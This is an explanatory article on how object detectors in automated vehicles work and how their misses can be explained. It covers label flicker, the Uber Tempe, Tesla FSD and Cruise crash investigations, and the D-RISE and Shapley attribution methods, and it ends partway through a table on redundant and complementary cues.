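# Interpretability of object detectors in autonomous driving

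## How a detector works and what it means to explain it

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image, or a reading from another sensor, and outputs boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles run detectors on frames from their cameras and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance). The software that predicts how other road users will move relies largely on these boxes, so it may not account for a pedestrian who has no box.

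Engineers can easily record what a detector output in a given frame, but it is harder to explain why, because the output depends on millions of numerical weights that were learned in training rather than chosen by a person. Interpretability research looks for ways to explain such outputs. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) review the methods in *Explaining What Machines See* and mention debugging, legal compliance and contesting automated decisions among the uses. They also note that most of the work concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and that research on detectors is still scarce. Detectors are harder to study because they produce many outputs per image, and each output combines what an object is with where it is.

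### One camera frame, step by step

Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian at the kerb. The classic way to find her is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), an old design that is easy to separate into stages. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) did this to study missed objects in *What's in the Black Box?*, and the steps here follow their account.

The first part of the network, the backbone, consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. These layers turn the pixels into feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the surrounding patch of the image. Most detectors produce these maps at several scales so that later parts of the network can locate and classify both small objects, such as a distant pedestrian, and large ones, such as a nearby bus.

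The detector next generates candidate boxes, starting from reference boxes called anchors at every cell of the feature map. Ren and colleagues used nine anchors per cell (three sizes, each in three shapes), which makes about 21,600 on a typical map of 2,400 cells. A small network gives each anchor an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether it contains an object of any kind, and adjusts its edges. The adjustments are relative to the anchor. For an anchor centred at pixel 400 and 100 pixels wide, a horizontal offset of 0.1 moves the centre to 410, and a width output of 0.2 stretches the box to 100 × e^0.2, or about 122 pixels. Only the boxes with the highest objectness go on to the next step, about 1,000 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels.

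The detector extracts the features inside each candidate box and passes them to a classifier, which assigns a score to every class and to "background", and a box regressor, which refines the box's position again. Most candidate boxes contain only road, sky or wall. To remove them, the detector discards every box whose class scores all fall below a set value, called the confidence threshold. Training does not determine this value. Miller and colleagues set it at 0.3, while Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5 in *Albireo*, a study of detectors on dashcam video. A box whose highest class score is 0.4, for pedestrian, would count as a detection at a threshold of 0.3 but be discarded at 0.5.

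Several of the surviving boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression ranks the boxes of each class by score and, starting with the highest, deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. This works well as long as the highest-scoring box is also the best placed, but otherwise it keeps that box and deletes a better-placed one.

The detector repeats all of this for each frame, and a tracker then links the boxes over time. Taherin and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the tracker keeps a Kalman filter for every object. The filter maintains an estimate of the object's position and motion, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It predicts where the box should be in the new frame, an assignment step pairs predictions with detections, and the tracker uses each match to correct the filter. Many trackers treat a new object as tentative and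 report it only after several matches. If a confirmed object has no match, the tracker can keep it for a few frames on prediction alone before dropping it.

### Other designs

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and most of the YOLO family, skip the proposal step and treat every anchor or grid position as a candidate box. RetinaNet has 163,206 candidates for the same 640 by 480 image, so its classifier has to do nearly all the work of rejecting background. One-stage detectors are faster and, according to Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, generally a little less accurate. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer detector that doesn't use anchors. It has a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, each of which gathers information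 from the whole image and then outputs either one labelled box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, which teaches the network not to produce duplicates, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. One-stage and transformer detectors have since become more similar. Of the three detectors that Taherin and colleagues tested, RF-DETR is a transformer and YOLO26x is a one-stage convolutional network, and neither needs non-maximum suppression. Both still output confidence scores and miss objects that score below the threshold.

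3D detectors differ mainly in how they build their feature maps. A lidar returns an irregular cloud of points, which most networks sort into a grid of columns ("pillars") or small cubes ("voxels") before applying convolutions. Multi-camera detectors convert the views from around the car into one map seen from above, and fusion detectors combine lidar and camera data. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the output box with seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. An error in the heading can make a parked car appear to be pulling out.

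### When a detection counts

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,000 square pixels with it out of a combined 5,000, an IoU of 0.6. At 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,500/5,500, or 0.45. The usual requirement is 0.5, so the first box counts as a detection and the second as a miss. The same 15-pixel shift would give a car 200 pixels wide an IoU of 0.86, which is one reason detectors score poorly on narrow and distant objects.

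Average precision summarizes a detector's results for one class in a single number. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also lets in more false boxes. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. "AP@50" counts a box as a match at an IoU of 0.5, while "mAP@50:95" averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The 3D datasets use their own variants. Waymo's also penalizes heading errors, and nuScenes replaces IoU with the distance between box centres because camera-only detectors often misjudge location badly. Whether an object counts as missed therefore depends partly on the dataset.

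These figures also depend on which frames go into the test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) took three traffic-sign detectors with high scores on a set of still images and ran them on the video recordings from which other researchers had picked those images. mAP@50 fell from 90.8% to 70.5% for YOLO-TS and from 94.5% to 65.7% for LENS-Net. The camera and roads were the same, but the still-image set had left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, so the drop reflects both the change to video and the harder pictures.

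A detector can miss the pedestrian at the kerb by outputting no box near her, a well-placed box with the wrong label, or a correctly labelled box that overlaps her too little. The detector may also find her and the tracker then lose her, which a test of the detector alone will not reveal. When Mishra and colleagues attached their tracking and filtering to YOLO-TS, the tracker failed to pass on 7.4% of the detections, mostly low-scoring ones from tracks it had not yet confirmed. *ByteTrack* (2021) traced missing objects and broken tracks to discarding low-scoring boxes, and recovered many by also matching those boxes to existing tracks. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) shows that, across score thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, this approach is less sensitive to the setting than the older tracker SORT.

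### Label flicker

Label flicker occurs when the detection of a single physical object changes label, appears or disappears from one frame to the next. It is easy to trigger. The table shows two invented cases over six consecutive frames, with a confidence threshold of 0.3.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian: score | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
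| Pedestrian: output | box | none | box | none | box | none |
| Speed sign: score for "60" | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Speed sign: score for "80" | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Speed sign: label | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The detector's output for the pedestrian switches between present and absent at each of the five steps, although her score stays within a band 0.07 wide. The same network would detect her in all six frames with a threshold of 0.25 and in none with a threshold of 0.5. The sign's label changes three times because two class scores are close and the detector reports the higher one. Neither score moves by more than 0.04, and the threshold plays no part. A detector that applies non-maximum suppression separately to each class may even keep both labels, as two boxes on one sign. *Bridging Images and Videos* (2022) calls this switching between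 labels "semantic flicker" and lists it among the common failures of trackers that handle many classes.

The scores often change because of something a person watching the video would barely notice. Taherin and colleagues mention partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur and changes of scale. Mishra and colleagues add the headlights of oncoming cars and the distortion caused by a camera reading out its picture row by row. Earlier, *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) found that detectors of the time were consistent across frames at rates between 83.2% and 97.1%, depending on the video dataset.

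Newer detectors still have this problem. Taherin and colleagues ran theirs on 200 dashcam clips and counted how often no box matched an object that the tracker had already confirmed and that had a recent score of at least 0.5. At least one such object went unmatched in 56% of the frames on which YOLO11x or RF-DETR ran, and in 61% for YOLO26x. This count overstates flicker, because some of the objects may have been hidden from view and some of the tracker's predictions may have drifted. But a rule that kept the boxes for such objects for up to two frames raised AP@50 from between 0.572 and 0.578 to 0.617. If most of the objects had really gone, the extra boxes should have lowered the score. Part of the gain may have come from running the detector on more frames, which the system with the rule also did. Keeping the boxes for five or eight frames made the results worse, because outdated boxes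 stayed on the screen.

For labels, Mishra and colleagues define a flip rate, the share of consecutive observations of one sign in which the label changes. The invented speed sign has a flip rate of three in five. Their system took a vote over the last five classifications of each sign and had a flip rate of 2.23%, which fell to 0.69% once they added a lock that changed a label only after sustained, more confident evidence for another. The system classified signs on every third frame and copied the label in between, which may have lowered both rates. The lock also raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but more stable labels are not always more accurate. A variant that locked on to the first confident label flipped less often than voting alone (1.24% against 2.23%) but was less accurate, because it kept its early mistakes.

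Average precision is blind to all this. Shuffle the frames of a video and the figure stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a Stability Index for 3D detectors, which compares the boxes for one object in two successive frames. It averages the agreement in location, size and heading and multiplies the result by a term for the confidence scores c₁ and c₂:

1 − |c₁ − c₂| / (c⁹⁹ − c⁰¹)

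Here c⁹⁹ and c⁰¹ are the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the detector's scores, and the term cannot fall below zero. They found no evident correlation between this index and mAP on the Waymo data. In the pedestrian's first step, the score falls from 0.34 to 0.28. If we assume the percentiles are 0.9 apart, the confidence term is 0.93, which is close to perfect even though the output is unstable. Much of the instability in such a case comes from a hard cut-off that happens to lie among the scores, and an explanation that focuses on the network may miss that.

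Flickering boxes affect the tracker and everything after it, since they can break the link between frames and produce a false velocity. Unstable labels were part of the events before an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Papers differ in what they mean by "detector flicker". *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) uses the term for a box that appears in one frame but in neither neighbouring frame, which usually means a false detection. Taherin and colleagues use it for a brief miss of a real object.

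### What "why was it missed?" can mean

People who ask why the detector missed the pedestrian in frame 2, whose score was 0.28, may want different kinds of explanation. Some may want to know which part of the input mattered. The answer would be a region of the picture, such as her legs, which hardly stand out from the dark road. An engineer may want to know which internal step failed. Perhaps a candidate box fitted her well but the classifier scored it as background. Miller and colleagues ask the question in this sense when they sort missed objects into five mechanisms by the component at fault. A crash investigator is more likely to ask what change would have produced a detection. The answer would be a counterfactual, a statement of what the detector would have output had one thing been different, such as the colour of her coat or the beam of the headlights.

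Explaining a miss in one sense does not explain it in the others. An engineer who knows that the classifier failed may still not know what in the picture made it fail, and a map that highlights the coat does not show that a lighter coat would have helped. True counterfactuals are also easy to find, and some explain little. The detector would have found her with a threshold of 0.25, but the same is true of every other object whose well-placed, correctly labelled box scored between 0.25 and 0.3, so the engineer learns very little about this miss. A causal account would have to combine the last two senses by identifying both a change that restores the detection and the step in the network through which it does so.

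Misses are harder to explain than detections in any of these senses. If the detector outputs a pedestrian with a score of 0.87, one can ask what raised that score, but a miss leaves no output box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that methods which trace influence backward through the network then have "no starting point to propagate from". This is true of the final output, but with access to the network's internals one can start from a candidate box that the detector rejected. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, uses the box closest to the missed object. In one of its examples, the box nearest a missed motorcycle had a motorcycle score of 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5, and the map for that box clearly highlighted the tank and the right throttle. In another, the top class was background and the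 runner-up was "person". Petsiuk and colleagues instead write the missing detection by hand, as a box in the right place with full certainty for the right class, and measure how close the detector's candidate boxes come to it.

To explain why a detector missed a pedestrian, a person has to know already that she was there and choose what to explain. One candidate box near her may fit her well but score only 0.28, while another scores 0.4 but overlaps her too little, and the two may fail for different reasons. In a two-stage detector, the proposal step may have removed every box in the area, so that the classifier never received her features. In a transformer, it is not obvious which object query should have detected her.

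Researchers have three main kinds of tool for these questions. One is attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on a chosen output and draws the scores as a map over the image. The map helps answer which parts of the input mattered if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model depends on.

Probing trains a small model on the network's frozen activations to test what information can be read from them. An early related method, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), uses a classifier to flag missed traffic signs from the detector's feature maps, which usually still respond where a sign was missed. The presence of this information does not explain why the detector did not use it.

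In an intervention, researchers deliberately change the scene, the input or an internal activation and record how the output changes. This is the most direct test of a counterfactual, but the result applies only to the change they made. For example, pasting a grey patch over a coat does not test how the detector would respond to a different coat.

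## What crash investigations reveal

After a crash, investigators usually work from the vehicle's logs, which record what its software detected, predicted and did, but seldom show why it did so. In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### The Tempe timeline

The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself at about 45 mph along a road with streetlights, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and used it to reconstruct how the software had labelled her. The table below condenses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental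 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 | other | lidar | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | lidar | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | lidar | alternates between static and the left lane |
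| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | lidar | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | lidar | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The usual scoring rules would therefore count her as a missed detection for the whole 5.6 seconds, even though the sensors had detected her and the software was tracking an object at her position.

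The changing labels did so much harm because of how Uber's software predicted movement. It gave most objects a goal based on their label. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already detected the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

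At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The lidar had been detecting the woman for a second, but the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted that the "vehicle" would stay still. By 3.9 seconds it had recorded a few new positions, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the SUV. The label then changed again and the prediction went back to static, as it did when the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

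A steady label might not have been enough to save the pedestrian. The software labeled her a bicycle for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for nearly all of that time it predicted that she would ride along the left lane. A longer history might have revealed that she was moving sideways, but no label in the timeline lasted long enough to test this. Even the correct label, "pedestrian", would have had to last. The NTSB explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed speed, and only while it continued to label them a pedestrian.

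At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in its lane, the SUV planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in its path and there was no longer room. Uber had programmed the vehicle to wait for one second before any emergency braking, because it worried that the vehicle would react violently to false alarms. It had also limited how hard the vehicle could brake, and if braking within that limit couldn't prevent a collision, the vehicle would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, and she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

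The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the SUV, but the feature switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they don't show that Volvo's detector would have recognized her that night.

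### Did darkness confuse the software?

Although the crash happened at night, the timeline gives little support for blaming the dark. All the labels in it came from radar and lidar, which send out their own radio waves or laser light and don't need street lamps. On the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. By then the software had already labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it changed the label twice more after she came into view. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than on the recording.

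Darkness may have contributed indirectly. Uber's software combined data from all three types of sensor to classify objects, and in daylight the camera images might have helped it settle on a classification earlier. The timeline doesn't show how much weight the software gave to the cameras, so this remains possible.

NTSB instead emphasizes the design, stating that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This explains the predicted path, but it explains the label less convincingly. By NTSB's own description, the software could label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians, but did not assign them a goal. It is unclear how the lack of a crosswalk would have led the system to label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

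Other explanations are possible. A person walking behind a bicycle has a mixed outline, and someone more than 50 metres away reflects relatively few lidar points, so small differences between scans could have changed the label. Perhaps two class scores were nearly equal, as they were for the invented speed sign in the previous section. The timeline lists only the highest-scoring label at each moment, so we can't tell whether the scores were close or the classifier gave high scores to several wrong labels in a row.

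According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

If Uber's account is right, the sensors had recorded enough to recognize the pedestrian despite the dark. But Uber's test of its new software on the crash recording doesn't identify what was wrong with the old classifier, because Uber had changed many things at once. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking, among other changes that NTSB does not specify. Uber also had six months to work on the software with this crash in mind, so success on this one recording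 is weak evidence of how the new version would have handled a different person with a bicycle.

### Hazards without a fault

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Judging by the logs, the equipment worked and the software followed its rules. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that stops working.

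ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit on what the system can do, such as a classifier that can't recognize people who are partly hidden. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers specified the system should do. Either may go unnoticed on most journeys. A triggering condition is a feature of the driving situation, such as low sun or an unusual object, that activates the weakness and makes the system react dangerously.

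In these terms, the unstable labels in Tempe point to a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded the tracking history was an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition is harder to identify. The lack of a crosswalk may have triggered the failure to predict the pedestrian's path. For the labels, the trigger could have been the bicycle, the distance, the lidar's viewing angle or some combination. Calling one of these the triggering condition implies that the software would not have failed without it, which someone would have to test.

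### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility is a much more likely cause of a group of crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

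The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and the same day opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation, under the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and starts from nine crashes, one of them fatal.

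In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses to its questions, and writes that in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

Failing to detect a vehicle is different from losing one that FSD had already detected, which may be the tracker's fault rather than the detector's. NHTSA does not say how many crashes involved each failure. The defect it alleges is in the software that should have detected the poor visibility and warned the driver, not in the detection of other vehicles. Glare could defeat both functions at once, so that the car misses the vehicle ahead and the driver gets no warning.

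These crashes can't show how much glare or dust increases the risk of a missed detection, because NHTSA selected them for their poor visibility. Estimating that risk would also require knowing how often FSD drove through similar conditions and detected everything it should have. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

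Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning rather than no crash, and the analysis gives no reason to think that the update would have helped in the other six.

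In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne dust or a strong light source. It notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. An ordinary dark road may therefore fall outside the definition, so the findings on glare and dust don't necessarily apply to crashes at night.

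NHTSA also asked for information that a normal crash log would not contain, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would allow a comparison across conditions that the nine crashes can't provide. The agency requested the thresholds that trigger the visibility warnings, along with counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. Uber had faced a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

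For each crash, NHTSA wants the logs, the video with and without the system's annotations, and a reconstruction of what the car's screen would have shown. It also wants Tesla to assess whether "direct photon counting", Tesla's newer way of processing camera data, would have improved object detection. Tesla has claimed that this method eliminates the effect of glare. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way, and NHTSA had planned to examine six incidents beyond the original nine.

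### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data, and Cruise published the firm's technical root-cause analysis in January 2024.

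Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off instead of staying where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

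The camera footage shows that the woman was at least partly visible, but it doesn't show why the network failed to use what the camera recorded. Training images of pedestrians mostly show whole people standing or walking, so a pair of legs beside a wheel may have been too unlike the training images. Engineers could test this idea by running the same network on other images of people partly under a vehicle, and then on images of the same people in full view.

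A company can fix the rule that turned a perception error into an injury without knowing what caused the error. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar crash. Uber made label changes less dangerous by keeping an object's tracking history.

### How far the logs go

In many crashes, the public doesn't know whether the automated system was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, his statement was the main evidence for this, and investigators had not yet confirmed it from the vehicle's data. Two days later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when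 car crossed a median* that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged in a fatal crash. Tesla had redacted the data, which limits what outsiders can learn about the cause.

The Tempe record is much fuller. It includes times, labels and predicted paths, so the NTSB could trace the error from one stage of the software to the next. The case for blaming the discarded tracking history is strong because investigators knew the rule for discarding it and could see the prediction return to static after the label changed. They had no comparable rule for the classifier, whose behaviour depended on learned weights.

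The record also covers only one encounter, though Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. If labels often alternated on those trips without anyone noticing, the alternation in Tempe was a routine weakness that this time occurred with a person in the road. If labels rarely alternated, something about this woman, her bicycle or her position was probably unusual for the software. The timeline of the crash is consistent with both explanations, and only logs from uneventful trips could distinguish them.

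Investigators could learn more by replaying the original sensor recordings through the exact software version that was running at the time, which in Tempe was 2018.071.3p1. Uber's own rerun used the original recording but different software. To test whether the bicycle caused the changing labels, investigators could remove the bicycle's lidar points from the recording and run the old classifier again. If the label then settled on "pedestrian", the bicycle would be a much better candidate for the triggering condition than the darkness. Outside researchers rarely have access to a manufacturer's network or recordings, so most of them study detectors that anyone can download.

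## Attribution by hiding parts of the input

An investigator can test whether a detector relies on a pedestrian's legs by covering the legs in the image and running the detector again. Methods based on this idea treat the detector as a black box, needing its outputs for altered images but not its weights or activations. An investigator could therefore use them on a manufacturer's detector, as long as the manufacturer agreed to run it on the altered images.

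The simplest version slides a blank square across the image and records how far the detector's score falls at each position. This can overlook important regions, because the detector may still recognize a pedestrian from her head when the square covers her legs. Later methods hide many parts of the image at once, in random combinations.

### D-RISE step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues designed D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which most later black-box methods build on or are compared with. It starts with a target, the box and label to be explained, and a set of random masks, usually 5,000. Each mask begins as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has an even chance of being visible or hidden. The program enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, which softens the edges between cells, then crops it at a random offset so that the edges fall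 in different places in each mask. Hidden areas of the image turn black. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a cell covers 40 by 30 pixels.

The detector then runs on every masked image. D-RISE collects the candidate boxes from each run, before the detector discards any, and compares each candidate box j with the target t:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

Pₜ and Pⱼ are the lists of class scores for the target and the candidate box. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if no class has a nonzero score in both lists. Oⱼ is the candidate's objectness, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't report it with each box. The three factors are multiplied, so a low value for any one of them makes the similarity low.

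Suppose that the target is a pedestrian with full certainty. In one masked image, a candidate box overlaps her with an IoU of 0.8, has class scores of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for bicycle and 0.1 for car, and has an objectness of 0.85. The cosine similarity is 0.88, and the product of all three factors is 0.60. If no other box comes closer, 0.60 becomes the weight w of that mask. D-RISE multiplies each of the N masks M by its weight and adds them up to make the map H:

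H = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

Parts of the image get high values if they were visible when the detector's output was close to the target. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that show it gives an average, which is easier to read. With 5,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about half of them, so the average ranks the pixels in nearly the same order as the total.

Here is an invented example with only four masks.

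| Mask | Similarity to target | Legs | Kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | visible | visible |
| 2 | 0.55 | visible | hidden |
| 3 | 0.10 | hidden | visible |
| 4 | 0.05 | hidden | hidden |

The mean of the four similarities is 0.325. The masks that show the legs average 0.575, while those that show the kerb average 0.35, close to the overall mean. This detection therefore depends heavily on the legs and hardly at all on the kerb.

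Four masks are too few for a real image. A stretch of wall that happened to be visible in masks 1 and 2 would get the same value as the legs, 0.575. Using thousands of random masks makes such coincidences rare. This took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card of the time, but one set of runs is enough to explain every detection in the image.

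Their maps often highlighted things outside the box. The detectors used ski poles to find skis, and the tap to find a sink. In the average of the maps for all detected people, the upper body mattered most. If the same is true of detectors in cars, it might help explain why the Cruise software did not classify the legs of the woman under the car. However, Cruise used a different network and its own training images.

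### Explaining a missed object

To explain a miss, the user supplies the object's true box and label as the target. In one image, the detector had missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map for the missing box still highlighted the backpack's straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the detector recognizes the relevant features in such cases and fails later, perhaps during non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the features. These guesses are reasonable, but the map doesn't test them. A backpack that the classifier scored slightly too low could produce the same map as one that non-maximum suppression deleted.

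The formula also contains no confidence threshold. The flickering pedestrian's score slipped from 0.34 to 0.28, and the detector found her in one frame but missed her in the other. The two D-RISE maps would probably still look almost identical. They can show what supports her score in each frame, but not why the output changed.

D-RISE is more useful when something in the scene lowers the score. Suppose the score averages 0.50 when masks hide a headlight and 0.15 when they show it. The headlight then has a value well below the mean, which suggests it interferes with the detection. When the detector assigns the wrong label, one can make maps for the true and predicted labels and subtract one from the other. Petsiuk and colleagues used this comparison on a television that the detector had labelled a microwave, and attributed the error to the objects around it.

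The method fails when every similarity is near zero. Suppose the four masks had scored 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The legs would average 0.015 and the kerb 0.02. Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit the range of values, so the kerb would be bright red on the map, although a difference of 0.005 means nothing. The similarities can all be near zero if the detector has no candidate box near the pedestrian. It can also happen if a manufacturer provides only the final boxes, because a missed pedestrian then has no box in most of the masked images. Anyone using such a map should check the similarity values before interpreting the colours.

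If a second pedestrian is nearby, the D-RISE map for a missed pedestrian can mostly explain how the detector found the neighbour. Suppose the missed pedestrian's own candidate box has an IoU of 0.8, the right class and an objectness of 0.1, for a similarity of 0.08. A confident detection of her neighbour whose box has an IoU of only 0.2 with her true box would have a similarity close to 0.2, and D-RISE keeps the higher value.

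### Shapley values and overlapping cues

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are patches of the image, and the winnings are the similarity to the target. A patch's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the similarity when it joins a set of patches that are already visible. For n patches and a similarity f, the value of patch i is:

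φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other patches, where |S| is the number of patches in S. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the patches could become visible.

If we treat the legs and the kerb as the only parts that vary, the four masks in the first example are enough to calculate their Shapley values. Showing the legs adds 0.50 whether or not the kerb is visible, and showing the kerb adds 0.05 whether or not the legs are, so these are their Shapley values. They add up to 0.55, the difference between showing both (0.60) and showing neither (0.05).

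Computing exact Shapley values requires running the detector on every combination of patches. A 16-by-16 grid would need 2²⁵⁶ runs, so practical methods use a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which works with any kind of model, runs the model on the sample and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It explains one number at a time, which for a detector can be the similarity to a target. *BSED* (2023) describes a Shapley method designed for detectors. It starts from a black image, estimates each pixel's contribution separately for different numbers of visible pixels, and averages the estimates.

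A single score for each patch can still mislead, because it doesn't show how the patches' effects combine. Suppose the detector can use a pedestrian's legs and her head. In one column of the table, the two cues are redundant, so either is nearly enough; in the other, they are complementary, and the detector needs both.

| | Redundant cues | Complementary cues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity with neither visible | 0.05 | 0.05 |
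| Legs only | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Head only | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of each cue | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Interaction | −0.45 | +0.55 |

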